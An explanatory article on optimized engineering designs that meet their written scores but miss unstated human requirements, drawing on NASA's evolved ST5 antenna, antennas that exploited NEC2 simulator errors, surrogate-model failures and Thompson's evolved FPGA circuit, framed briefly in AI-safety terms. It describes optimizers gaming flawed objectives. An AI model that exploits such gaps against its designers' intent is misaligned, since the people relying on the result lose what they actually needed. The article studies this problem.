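# Simulation-optimized engineering designs that violate unstated human requirements

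## What does it mean to let physics judge a design?

In design optimization, a computer searches for the best version of an engineered object, such as a wing, a circuit, or a bracket. An engineer defines the range of possible designs and a way to score them, and a program tries candidates until the score stops improving. The score often comes from physics, through a simulation or a measurement on a real device. The method works well and many industries rely on it, but it has a well-documented problem. The search can return a design that meets every written requirement and that its owners still cannot use. For example, the design may be impossible to manufacture, its interior may be impossible to inspect, or it may stop working when moved to another building.

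The best-known cases include antennas that NASA engineers evolved by computer, circuits that relied on stray physical effects, absurdly thick lenses, and metal parts too intricate to manufacture. Many of these are not cases of a computer exploiting a faulty simulator, though people often retell them that way. Some of the circuits were scored on real chips rather than in a simulator. One of the antennas was a success and flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft, as Eiben and Smith recount in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*.

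AI safety researchers are interested in physical engineering because it seems possible to define success there without referring to people. That would matter if AI systems turn out to be safer without a human model (a representation of people's preferences, approval or behavior). *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay calling for more work on such systems, gives theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as examples of human-independent tasks, but acknowledges that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about.

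### The search loop

A search of this kind needs a design space, an objective, an evaluator and a search method. The design space is a list of adjustable numbers, each with a permitted range. Two numbers are enough for a plain rectangular wing, the span and the chord (the distance from front edge to back). The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as weight or drag. The evaluator is whatever scores each design on that objective, and the search method determines which design to try next.

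Martins and Ning, in *Engineering Design Optimization*, a textbook, write the design as a vector $x = [x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n]$ and the objective as a function $f(x)$, which has to yield a single number for any design. The task is then to find the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ smallest while every $x_i$ stays within its bounds and the design respects any further constraints, such as a limit on stress. (An engineer who wants to maximize something minimizes its negative.)

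In the conventional process, an engineer reviews each analysis, decides whether the design is good enough, and changes it based on experience. In optimization, a program makes these decisions "strictly based on numerical values" of the objective and constraints. This makes the process fast, but it removes the engineer who might have seen from the drawing that there was no room for a drill. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to yield a valid and practical design, so people still have to assess the result, change the objective or the constraints, and run the search again.

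*AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a narrowed blood vessel to hold it open. The design space had about 1,650 parameters, from the width of the struts to tiny bumps on the edge of each bend. The search method was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, which read the results of each simulation and wrote the next designs. The evaluator was a finite-element simulation, which divides a part into thousands of small blocks and computes how each one deforms. Each run took about two hours, and the search was limited to fifteen runs.

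The objective was to reduce the 90th percentile of strain in the stent's 60 bends, because strain largely determines whether the metal is damaged. The constraints required the expanded stent to be as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal. Strain fell by 32%. The language model searched for designs, but people wrote the objective, the constraints, the simulation set-up and the rules that keep a design buildable, including a minimum width of 0.57 mm at the tip of each bend.

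### An evolutionary algorithm, step by step

Most of the older cases used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better-scoring designs in a population, varies them at random and repeats. Researchers in that field call the objective a fitness function. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes one run in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and fit in 100 cells of an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip with logic cells and wiring that software can reconfigure.

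The run began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying all the switch settings for the 100 cells. To score a string, the program loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts, each of one of two tones, and recorded the output voltage. The score increased with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones.

The program then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and selected parents for the other 49 places by rank, so that the top string would have, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. With probability 0.7 it applied crossover, which joins the front part of one parent's string to the back part of another's. Finally, it mutated the strings by flipping bits at random, on average 2.7 per string, and sent the new fifty back to the chip for scoring.

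This continued for 5,000 generations. At five seconds per candidate, the scoring alone comes to about two weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project. The best of the first fifty strings produced a constant output whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero because of noise.

Very little in this procedure is specific to circuits. Eiben and Smith point out that the only components of an evolutionary algorithm that depend on the problem are the translation from strings into designs and the fitness function. People must therefore build anything they want from the result into one of those two components, or add it afterwards. Eiben and Smith count it as a strength that these algorithms are "blind to human preconceptions", since they find effective designs that an expert would be unlikely to draw. But an experienced engineer's preconceptions include a good deal of knowledge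 about what a factory can make.

Gradient-based search calculates how a small change in each variable would affect the score, then moves all the variables at once in the direction that improves it. *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization* (2011) reports that this method can handle up to millions of variables in a few hundred evaluations. An evolutionary algorithm typically needs far more evaluations, but it requires only the scores, which can even come from a voltmeter.

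### What the engineer writes down

A written specification for a part usually covers the loads it must carry or the frequencies it must handle, the space it must fit into, and a limit on its mass. The people who commission the part also assume that a shop can make it, that a technician can check and repair it, that it will still work after someone moves it to another site, and often that somebody on the team can understand why it works. These are unstated requirements, things people need from a design but did not put in the objective or the constraints.

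These requirements go unstated because a human designer would not normally need to hear them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, that fitness functions often lack the implicit knowledge of experts, who never thought to rule out solutions they would find ridiculous. In an elementary example from Martins and Ning, a search for the lightest structure with no lower bound on thickness settles on a negative thickness, because that gives negative weight. They also mention a vehicle that is as light as possible but too expensive to manufacture, a more realistic case of what they call the "right answer to the wrong question".

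A computer can optimize for more than performance. Sekanina notes in *Evolvable Hardware* that a fitness function for circuits can include power consumption or chip area. But someone has to think of each requirement first and find a way to express it as a number.

Even careful people miss requirements. Starostina and colleagues avoided percentage limits because a design can meet one by changing the denominator. A longer stent, for example, shortens by a smaller percentage without being any better. However, their simulation left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon before use. In a fuller model that included crimping, one of the earlier designs still showed less strain than the original but needed about 16% more crimping force. That increase may be harmless, but the score would not have reflected even a 60% increase.

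### Three faults

Several different things can go wrong in such a search, and they need different repairs.

*Simulator error* occurs when the evaluator misrepresents physics, so the design would not perform as scored. For example, if a program ignores air resistance on anything thinner than a millimeter, a search might return a propeller with half-millimeter blades.

An *omitted requirement* is a fault in which the score is physically accurate but the objective has no term for something people need. For example, a pump casing may be exactly as light and strong as computed but have bolts that no wrench can reach.

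With *narrow test conditions*, the score is right only for the few conditions tested. A thermostat circuit tested only on a laboratory bench at 20 °C, for example, works perfectly there but drifts in an unheated garage.

If a design would not perform as scored when built, the fault is simulator error. If it would perform as scored but fail in another room, in another season or on another copy of the same device, the fault is narrow test conditions. If it would perform everywhere and people still have no use for it, the fault is an omitted requirement. The first test applies even to designs that cannot be built. A bracket that no machine can produce may still pass, because it would carry its load if it existed. In that case, the objective omitted the requirement that a machine be able to produce the bracket.

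These categories overlap somewhat. Narrow test conditions could fairly be called an omitted requirement, since nobody specified that the design had to work in an unheated garage. They are worth separating because they need different fixes. Narrow test conditions call for more trials of a quantity the engineers already measure, while an omitted requirement calls for measuring a new one. The plate of negative thickness is also hard to classify. It counts as simulator error because no real plate has negative weight, but one extra constraint fixes it. A design can also have several faults. The stent design that needed more crimping force had about 25% less strain than the original in the simple model and 14% less in the fuller one. Simulator error may explain some of the gap between those figures, but the fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy, so they are not strictly comparable.

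Simulator error is easiest to see with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation that replaces a slow physics simulation during a search. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design of Insulated-Gate Bipolar Transistor Power Modules* (2026) describes a search that used a surrogate to predict stress in the ceramic layer of power electronics. The surrogate underestimated stress most for the designs that the search picked for low stress, by about a quarter in the first round. Its three largest errors on test designs were all for thin ceramic with thick copper on both faces, a combination with only one training example. Adding simulations in the regions where the search kept ending up removed most of the error for the best compromise designs.

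### Scoring in simulation and scoring on hardware

The evaluator can be software or a real device. In what Sekanina calls extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores the candidates and only the final circuit goes onto a chip. In intrinsic evolution, the approach Thompson took, every candidate runs on real hardware. Physics simulations often run much faster than real time, as Lehman and colleagues note, so a search can get through many more generations. But a simulation rarely matches the world exactly, and a search can end up amplifying the small differences.

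Intrinsic evolution avoids that problem because it uses no model of the physics that could be wrong. Measurement errors can still affect the search. The calibration constants in Thompson's fitness function imply that his voltage integrator read a 1 kHz wave about 0.7% higher than a 10 kHz one. Without the correction, that difference was enough to trap the search on useless circuits that passed their input straight to their output. Thompson also used intrinsic evolution because he wanted the search to freely use the real behavior of the silicon, which a conventional designer would restrict to keep the circuit understandable.

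A real chip has its own manufacturing quirks and sits in one particular room, and a search that tests candidate designs on that chip may come to rely on any of these conditions. Thompson warned that evolved circuits can become "tailored too specifically to the exact conditions prevailing during evolution". A search can't exploit the quirks of individual chips in a simulator that leaves them out. Moving from simulation to hardware therefore removes simulator error but increases the risk that a design will work only under the test conditions.

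Even a perfect simulator would eliminate only simulator error. Narrow test conditions would be easier to fix, because testing a thousand temperatures would take only computer time, but someone would still have to specify them. Omitted requirements would still be missing. The simulator could calculate the pump casing's strength and weight exactly, and the bolts would still be out of reach. Martins and Ning make the general point that if the objective does not represent what the designer intends, it does not matter how precisely anyone computes it.

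Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, has some numbers on this from the design of genetic circuits, stretches of DNA that make a cell carry out simple logic. Flynn let a cheap simulator pick the best design from a set and measured how much that choice gave up on a more demanding reference score:

$$\text{Reg} = \max_{d} s_{\text{ref}}(d) - s_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{cheap}})$$

Here $d_{\text{cheap}}$ is the design that the low-compute simulator picks, and Flynn rescales the result so that 0 means the best available design and 1 the worst. The median loss was 0.195 when the reference was the quality of the circuit's signal, which is fairly close to what that simulator computes. It rose to 0.467 when the reference was growth burden, the drain on the host cell. The simulator does not represent metabolic load at all, so however much an engineer improved its model of the signal, the score would still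 leave that load out. The exact sizes of the losses deserve some caution because Flynn's reference scores combine measurements of single gates, not of whole circuits in living cells.

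## What did NASA's evolved antennas show about missing requirements?

In March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, carrying a crooked wire antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It met its written requirements, and the mission ended successfully. The engineers had run the evolutionary search twice. Between the runs, they learned that their first objective had left out several things they needed from the antenna, and they recorded how they dealt with each one.

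### The specification

Each ST5 satellite was about half a meter across, with one antenna on top and another underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) list NASA's requirements for these antennas in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. The main one concerned gain, which measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction compared with an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power equally in all directions. Gain was measured in dBic, a decibel scale on which 0 means "as strong as the imaginary antenna" and the "c" stands for circular polarization, in which the wave's electric field rotates as the wave travels. The gain had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees from the vertical, all the way around the satellite.

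The requirements also limited the voltage standing-wave ratio, which Linden, later one of the ST5 designers, explains in the doctoral thesis *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (1997). If an antenna and its cable are poorly matched, part of the signal reflects at the junction and interferes with the incoming wave, so the voltage is higher at some points along the cable than at others. The ratio is the highest voltage divided by the lowest, and a perfect match gives 1. ST5 required a ratio under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz and under 1.5 at the receiving frequency of 7,209.125 MHz. By the standard formula, those limits allow about 0.8% and 4% of the power to reflect. Finally, the antenna had to weigh less than 165 g and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm (six inches) high and wide.

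NASA had already hired a laboratory at New Mexico State University, which designed a conventional antenna made of four intertwined helical wires. Besides the written gain requirement, the mission managers had issued a "desired" gain pattern that favored angles near the horizon, and the laboratory designed for that pattern. Its antenna did not strictly meet the written requirement, but the managers accepted it. Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote more bluntly in a 2004 submission that it "did not meet the mission requirements" while their own antenna did. Both accounts come from the team with the competing antenna, but they suggest that the written specification did not exactly match what the managers would accept, and that a human contractor could take the difference into account.

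### How the search built and scored an antenna

The NASA team decided in advance that its antenna would have four identical arms, each a quarter turn from the next, so the software had to design only one arm and copy it three times. One of the team's two algorithms represented an arm as a short program of construction commands, similar to those that steer a drawing turtle in the teaching language Logo. The command *forward(length, radius)* adds a straight wire and moves to the end of it. The commands *rotate-x*, *rotate-y* and *rotate-z* each turn the direction of travel about the named axis.

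Every arm starts with a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. The program *rotate-z(0.5236) forward(1.0, 0.032)* then turns 30 degrees about the vertical axis and adds a wire 1 cm long with a radius of 0.032 cm. The commands form a tree, and the wire forks where a command has two successors. Mutation and crossover change the tree, so the search can add a fork as easily as it can lengthen a wire. The team's other algorithm did not allow forks and described each arm as a list of coordinates, with twelve numbers for an arm of four segments.

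For the branching algorithm, the team combined three factors into one score, which the search minimized:

$$F = \text{vswr} \times \text{gain} \times \text{outlier}$$

The *vswr* factor is the product of the two standing-wave ratios, with a penalty for high values. For transmission, the program added twice the amount by which the ratio exceeded 1.15, so a ratio of 1.3 counted as 1.6. Any ratio below 1.1 counted as 1.1, because the team saw no reason to reduce it further.

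The program calculated the other two factors from the gain, sampled in 5-degree steps over the angles of interest. Both factors start at 1. The *gain* factor rises by 0.1 for each decibel by which a sampled direction falls short of 0.5 dBic, and the *outlier* factor rises by 0.1 for each direction in which the gain is zero or below. A single direction at −1 dBic would thus add 0.15 to the gain factor and 0.1 to the outlier factor. The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21.

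Linden had warned in 1997 that when a program minimizes a product, one factor close to zero can hide bad values in all the others. None of the three ST5 factors can fall below 1, so an excellent match to the cable could not make up for an antenna that could not receive signals from half its directions.

The team also allowed for errors in simulation and manufacture. The 0.5 dBic target left some room for simulation error, since the requirement was only 0 dBic. To allow for imprecise manufacture, the program scored each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. Simulating the whole satellite would have been very slow, so the program modeled the antenna on an infinite metal plane. The team then rechecked the designs on a plane with the shape and size of the satellite's top.

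The best branching antenna, named ST5-3-10, met the gain requirement when the team measured it in a radio test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its standing-wave ratios were slightly too high, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They also conceded that the antenna was "slightly difficult to manufacture" without automated machines for bending and soldering wire, a difficulty that the formula for $F$ did not penalize.

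### What changed between the runs

*Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) reports that while the first antennas were going through flight-qualification tests, the mission switched to a different launch vehicle, which would put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic at every angle within 40 degrees of the vertical. This was a modest requirement, about a third of the strength of a hypothetical antenna that radiates equally in all directions, but the four-arm design could not meet it.

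The four-arm antennas had a dead spot directly overhead because of their symmetry, as Linden, Hornby and colleagues point out in a paper written after the launch. The horizontal current in each arm is equal and opposite to the current in the arm across from it, so their radiation cancels overhead. Vertical current does not radiate along its own axis, so it cannot fill the gap. Every four-arm antenna of this type has this dead spot, whatever the shape of its arms. A heavier penalty for poor overhead gain would not have helped, because every design available to the search had the same flaw. The team had to change the design space, and switched to a single arm.

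The dead spot was harmless under the original specification because the satellites would never have needed to transmit in that direction. It would therefore be unfair to call the missing requirement an oversight. But the first antenna had no margin there, so it became useless as soon as the requirements changed.

The team made two other changes that had little to do with the orbit. It banned branching, because it had struggled to fabricate branching antennas precisely enough. This is an omitted requirement of the plainest kind, and it is striking that the team ran into it after taking manufacturing error into account. The random changes to angles and thicknesses favored antennas that could tolerate errors of the size the team had simulated. They did not favor antennas that a technician could build accurately in the first place. (Metal 3D printing has fabrication limits of its own.)

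The other change accounted for the satellites' rotation. Each satellite spins at about 40 revolutions per minute, so a ground station receives signals from every side of the antenna in 1.5 seconds. The written specification set only a minimum gain for each direction. An antenna whose gain swung between 0 and 6 dBic on every turn could have complied, although the signal on the ground would have pulsed. Lohn and colleagues had reported only small ripples in the first antenna's pattern, but the formula used to score it did not reward smoothness. For the second run, the team replaced the formula's outlier factor with a smoothness factor based on the standard deviation of the gain around the satellite at each angle from the vertical.

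The new gain factor shows how much judgment can go into a purely physical objective. The team chose a separate target and weight for each angle. The target was 2 dBic from the vertical to 80 degrees. The penalty for a shortfall was one point per decibel down to 0 dBic and three points per decibel below that, multiplied by the weight. At the receiving frequency, angles from 40 to 80 degrees had a weight of 1, while those closer to the vertical had a weight of 0.1. The overhead target was far above the required −5 dBic, but the low weight let the search trade away overhead gain for improvements at the more important angles. The engineers based these weights on what they thought the mission needed, not on electromagnetic theory.

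With this revised set-up, the team evolved and prototyped new antennas in less than a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a short NASA summary, says that the team built and tested two of them and that NASA approved one for the mission. The satellites launched on March 22, 2006.

### How good was the antenna that flew?

Linden and colleagues compared the evolved and conventional antennas using a mock-up of the satellite. They report an efficiency of 38% with conventional antennas on the top and bottom, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved antennas. They estimate that the first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and fabricate, compared with five for the contractor's. The evolved antenna also had fewer parts that could fail, because it didn't need the phasing circuit that the conventional helical antenna used to produce circular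 polarization.

These figures need some qualification, because the contractor had optimized its antenna for a different gain pattern, with the highest values near the horizon, and all the comparisons come from the team that evolved the competing antenna. In 2004 Lohn and colleagues from that team called the first evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, but in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) wrote that both had outperformed it. According to a bibliographer's note on the 2011 paper, NASA also flew conventional helical antennas, so the 93% pairing may never have flown. Even with these qualifications, an evolved antenna was ready within a month of a major change in requirements, passed NASA's tests, and flew.

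The same group evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned NASA relay satellite with an array of 46 such elements. The specification set no maximum height, although the engineers wanted the elements to be short and light. They restricted the search to heights between three and four wavelengths, roughly 44 to 59 cm, so that it could not produce a very tall antenna for a little more gain. This is a simple way to handle a requirement that nobody has turned into a number, but the objective had no term for height, so it did not reward shorter antennas within that range.

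Even the written requirements were hard to meet. The search could use up to about 25 million evaluations, and only one of the 23 designs that reached the final stage exceeded the specification. The team refined that design with a more accurate simulator and built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The specification required two types of element, one to receive only and one to transmit and receive, but the evolved design could do both jobs, an unanticipated benefit that would make testing and assembly cheaper. Linden and colleagues let the mission managers choose between this antenna and a human-designed one.

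### Antennas that fooled the simulator

Other antenna searches did exploit errors in their simulators, and Linden documented some of the clearest examples years before ST5. The simulator was NEC2, a widely used program that divides each wire into short segments and calculates the current in each one. It assumes that wires touch only at the ends of segments. If two wires cross anywhere else, NEC2 may calculate no gain or far too much. An evolutionary algorithm discards the designs with no calculated gain and breeds from those whose calculated gain is impossibly high.

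Linden tried to evolve branching, tree-like antennas for the Arecibo radio telescope, and two early results had computed peak gains of up to 20.7 decibels, more than 100 times the gain of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Linden judged these values false "in all likelihood", because the tangled wires almost certainly crossed in places where NEC2 does not allow it. Linden based this judgment on the drawings and did not report building the antennas. The thesis also describes them as very hard to construct and too cumbersome for the telescope, so the designs combined a likely simulator error with an omitted requirement.

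In a related search, Linden had the program leave out any wire that crossed an earlier one, which reduced the number of impossible designs. In *Design of Antennas from Primitive Shapes Using Genetic Algorithms*, Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) describe adding a similar precaution, "early shorting prevention", to a much newer program that assembles antennas from simple shapes, presumably to catch designs whose metal parts touch and short-circuit the feed.

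A simulator can also be wrong without any search exploiting the error. Like the ST5 team, Linden simulated antennas over an infinite metal plane. For one crooked-wire antenna, the calculated gain varied by about 1 decibel over most of the sky, but the measured gain varied by about 5. The real metal sheet was only 1.2 meters wide, and its edge reflected some of the signal. Simulating the real sheet reproduced the measured variation fairly well, but it took more than 24 hours instead of a few seconds, which was too slow for a search that needs thousands of simulations.

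To save time, Linden's program fitted a simple statistical formula, called a surrogate model, to the designs it had already simulated and used it to predict the scores of new ones. Some designs with phenomenal predicted scores "failed miserably" in the real simulation because they lay outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. Linden found it crucial to simulate every design selected for the breeding population based on its predicted score. With that safeguard, the surrogate still saved about a quarter of the simulations.

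### Neural networks and radio chips

Engineers now use neural networks as surrogates for antennas and for the metal structures on radio chips, and the problem has followed them there. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call it the "optimization illusion". They design inductors and transformers, the small metal coils that take up much of the area of a radio chip. Let $J$ measure how far a coil's electrical response is from the target response $\bar{y}$, let $\hat{f}$ be the surrogate and $f$ the full simulation. The search returns a layout $\hat{x}$ for which

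$$J(\hat{f}(\hat{x}), \bar{y}) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad J(f(\hat{x}), \bar{y}) \gg 0$$

The surrogate predicts an almost perfect coil, but the full simulation shows a poor one. As with the power-module surrogate, there are too few training examples where the search ends up. Song and colleagues note that a surrogate can do well on test examples and still fail in this way. Their remedy is to add training examples whose performance differs as much as possible from that of the existing ones, and to check the result with the full simulation.

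They also describe a fault specific to networks that skip the search and go directly from a target to a layout. Several different coils may have the same electrical response. If a coil with two turns and a coil with three turns would both work, a network trained to minimize its average squared error tends to produce one with two and a half turns, which may meet neither the electrical target nor the chip factory's rules. For the same reason, wires can come out thinner than the factory's minimum. The network can produce these unmanufacturable layouts even when the physics of its training examples is entirely correct. Song and colleagues therefore build the factory's rules into the choice of layout.

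A surrogate model can be useful without being very accurate if someone checks its results. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) reports on four flat antennas for frequencies between 22 and 30 GHz. The network's predictions of how little power each would reflect were within 1.5 decibels of a full simulation for three antennas and 5.5 decibels off for the fourth. All four met the target of reflecting no more than a tenth of the power somewhere in the intended band. But low reflection alone does not guarantee that a design sends a signal anywhere useful, since a plain resistor at the end of the cable also reflects very little power and does not work as an antenna.

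Some machine-designed circuits have performed well when built and measured. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes an amplifier whose metal pattern came from a neural network and a genetic algorithm. The prototype delivered about 25 watts at a peak efficiency of 51% to 63% between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz. Engineer Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used a similar combination to design antennas, filters and power splitters, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million program under Sengupta to automate more of this work. The group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look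 like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarizes an article by Sengupta.

In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta mentions "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". According to the article, the AI can produce faulty arrangements and elements that do not work.

A group at the University of Southern California does not use surrogates. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), a university article, describes doctoral student Vinay Chenna's method. The program divides a chip component into tiny pixels on up to seven layers of metal and starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at random, runs a full simulation after each change, and keeps the change only if performance improves. Chenna restricted the program to layouts that existing factories can make,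 and the commercial manufacturer Tower Semiconductor has made the chips. His amplifiers reached more than 30% efficiency at the high frequencies that car radar uses.

The ST5 team learned about its fabrication problem by trying to build branching antennas, whereas Chenna could start from a factory's published limits. But neither Chenna nor his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for almost thirty years, can explain why the new layouts work so well. Nothing in their program favored layouts that an engineer could understand. An engineer who later needs to adapt a chip to a different frequency, or find out why a batch is failing, may have little choice but to run another search.

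## How did an evolved chip come to depend on effects its makers had ruled out?

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a tone discriminator at the University of Sussex that became the best-known circuit its own creator struggled to explain. It distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 32 logic cells and no clock, and some of those cells had no wired path to the output. Thompson scored the candidates on a real chip, so the circuit's faults came from narrow test conditions and omitted requirements rather than simulator error. He tested the candidates on one corner of one chip, within a 10 °C temperature range, and did not score them on whether they followed the rules that digital engineers use to keep circuits understandable and easy to copy.

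### The chip and the task

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 cells in a 64 × 64 grid, and let the search configure one 10 × 10 corner. Each cell exchanged signals only with its four neighbors. It could compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, or use one input to choose between two others. It could also pass a neighbor's signal through unchanged. These choices took 18 configuration bits per cell, or 1,800 for the corner.

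Every connection inside the XC6216 carries signals in only one direction, so no string of bits can join two outputs together and damage the chip. Thompson could therefore load random strings without checking them. Xilinx had built the rule against joining outputs into the hardware, so a search could not break it, but engineers followed most other rules of digital design only by habit.

With a clock, the task would have been trivial. Davidson (1997) explains in *Creatures from primordial silicon* that a conventional designer would count the clock ticks between the peaks of the input wave and find ten times as many for the slower tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also have worked, because together they charge at a known rate. The search had access to neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasted 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.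 Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine feature based on interviews at Sussex, compares the task to telling a year from a decade using only the second hand of a watch, without counting. Many people told Thompson it was impossible, or at least thought so.

### The score

The fitness function was:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

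Here the integrator reading $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over the half second that test tone $t$ lasts. $S_1$ is the set of five 1 kHz tones, and $S_{10}$ is the set of five 10 kHz tones. The calibration constants are $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$.

An ideal circuit outputs 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Because of the absolute value, either tone can get the high voltage. Thompson wanted to accept as many solutions as possible so that one would be easier to find.

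The sums also gave partial credit. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and logical 1, and those runs failed. With the integrator, a circuit could score a little better as soon as its average output differed slightly between the tones. But the score therefore also rewarded in-between voltages, which a digital circuit is not supposed to have.

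The formula uses only the voltage on a single pin during ten bursts of input. It has no term for temperature, other chips of the same model, or whether an engineer could follow the circuit diagram.

### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit in the population changed over the run:

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
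|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady 5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, to the eye | Steady 5 V, to the eye |

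Rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100, and the last 900 generations brought no visible change. The final output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed, with no perceptible delay.

The intermediate stages show that the circuit was not working digitally. At generation 220, the high part of the copied wave contained an oscillation faster than the cells can switch between 0 and 1. At generation 1,100, the circuit responded neatly to the 1 kHz tone. That neat response was gone by generation 1,400, when a messier circuit scored better. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

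### Rules that the search did not have

A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that almost any input drives the output fully to a logical 1 or a logical 0. While switching, the output passes through every voltage in between. Digital engineers follow rules about feedback and timing that let them ignore those voltages. If a path leads from a gate's output back to its own input, the loop may act only at set moments, so that every gate has time to settle before its inputs change again. A clock usually marks those moments, but in designs without one, neighboring parts of the circuit signal to each other instead.

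The rules prevent circuits such as a NOT gate with its output wired to its own input. If the input is 1, the output should be 0, but the output is also the input, so neither value is consistent in Boolean logic. The real gate will oscillate or hover at some intermediate voltage, depending on the details of its transistors and wiring. Engineers who forbid such loops don't have to work out which will happen.

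Thompson points out that without such rules, a person designing on paper would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit at once. The rules divide a circuit into parts that affect each other in a few known ways. They also make a design portable, because slight differences in gate speed between chips matter little if every gate has time to settle.

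Thompson left all of these rules out on purpose. "I allow evolution to write all the design rules," he told Taubes. A feedback loop that raised the score survived, whether it worked through digital logic or through a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1. In a commercial project, the missing rules would have been unstated requirements.

### Which cells mattered

To find out which parts of the final circuit affected its performance, Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output. Only about half of the circuit lay on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant 0 or 1, and retested the circuit. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another.

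The program had trouble with some cells in the top-left corner. Fixing any one of them lowered the score too little to detect, even in tests longer than those in the evolutionary run, but fixing all of them together did noticeable harm. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for occasional spikes.

Only 32 cells affected the circuit's behavior. Several of them were missing from the diagram of connected cells because no wired path led from them to the output. Davidson's article counted five disconnected cells in addition to the 32, and Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular retelling, gives a total of 37. But Thompson's paper says that the circuit used only 32 cells, and Taubes reports that the other 68 could stay at a constant voltage with no effect, so there could not have been five more that affected it.

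The disconnected cells were also less vital than the retellings suggest. According to Damn Interesting, disabling any one of them destroyed the circuit's ability to distinguish the tones. But when Thompson held the output of one of those in the top-left corner constant, the circuit only produced some stray pulses or responded slightly late to a new tone. Doing the same to the cell at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit. Two live signals passed through that cell, but no other cell used the output he held constant.

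Thompson suggested that the disconnected cells might affect their neighbors through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one component disturbs another nearby. He offered these only as possibilities, though Lehman and colleagues present electromagnetic coupling as an established fact. In 1999, he and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published a further analysis that explained what the disconnected cells do. All of them lie on or beside the route of signals whose timing is critical. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays of those signals in a simulation, the result was similar to interfering with the cells. They did not establish which physical effect carries the influence.

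### Heat, cold and other silicon

During the run, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the final circuit had a comfortable margin for error. Its output was a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, the output flickered between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell.

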